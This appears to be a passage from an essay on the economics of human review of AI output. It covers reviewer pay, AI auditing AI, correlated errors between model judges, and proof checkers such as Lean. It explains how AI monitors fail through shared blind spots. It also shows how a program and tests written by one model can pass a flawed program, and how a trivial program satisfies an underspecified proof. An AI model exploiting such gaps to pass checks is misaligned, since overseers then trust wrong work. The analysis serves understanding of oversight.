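None of this measures what employers pay for review. A shortage of reviewers should raise their pay, but students may be leaving because they expect AI to do the reviewing too. Enrollment would fall in either case, but a rising pay premium for experienced reviewers would suggest that verification is becoming scarce. Zana Buçinca, who studies how people work with AI, told Time that "we're killing the path to become an expert" while assuming that experts will be there to oversee the systems.

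### Can AI do the auditing?

AI can do part of the auditing at a very low price. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to replace human verifiers with AI as computing gets cheaper, and warn that this creates false confidence because the AI verifier shares blind spots with the AI it checks. Their model assumes a very large penalty for these shared blind spots. The measurements of error correlation described earlier suggest a more moderate problem. In the example of two models with 2% error rates and a correlation of 0.5, the second model caught about half of the first one's errors.

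Suppose the answers are yes or no, and a human reviewer looks only at the 2% of cases where the two models disagree. The first model is wrong in half of those. With the earlier assumptions about skill, stakes and pay, each case reviewed adds $50 to the reviewer's pay instead of $2. But 5,000 answers produce only about 100 cases to review, so the same amount of AI advice provides work for far fewer reviewers.

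Nobody looks at the other 98% of answers, where the models agree, and about 1% of those are wrong. A person could look for these shared errors by checking a random sample, but they may be hard to recognize. If training raised the chance of catching one by only 20 percentage points, a reviewer who checked 5,000 of these answers would earn an extra $2,000 a year and need 75 years to recover the cost of training. Adding more AI judges helps less than adding independent ones would, since Kohli found that nine AI judges were worth about two independent opinions.

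An AI auditor is more useful when it gathers evidence than when it gives a second opinion. If it runs a program and the program crashes, the crash is evidence regardless of the models' assessments. However, if the same model writes the program and the tests, both may contain the same misinterpretation of the task, and the program will pass despite the error.

Mathematical proof needs the least trust in the model. Programs called proof checkers, such as Lean, test each step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof, or whether the AI is usually reliable. The user has to trust only the checker's small core and the statement that the proof establishes. Catalini and colleagues also count predicted protein structures as easy to verify, but testing one in a laboratory is slow and expensive.

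Even a valid proof can establish the wrong statement. Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, along with a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input, and someone has to understand what the program is for to notice the omission.
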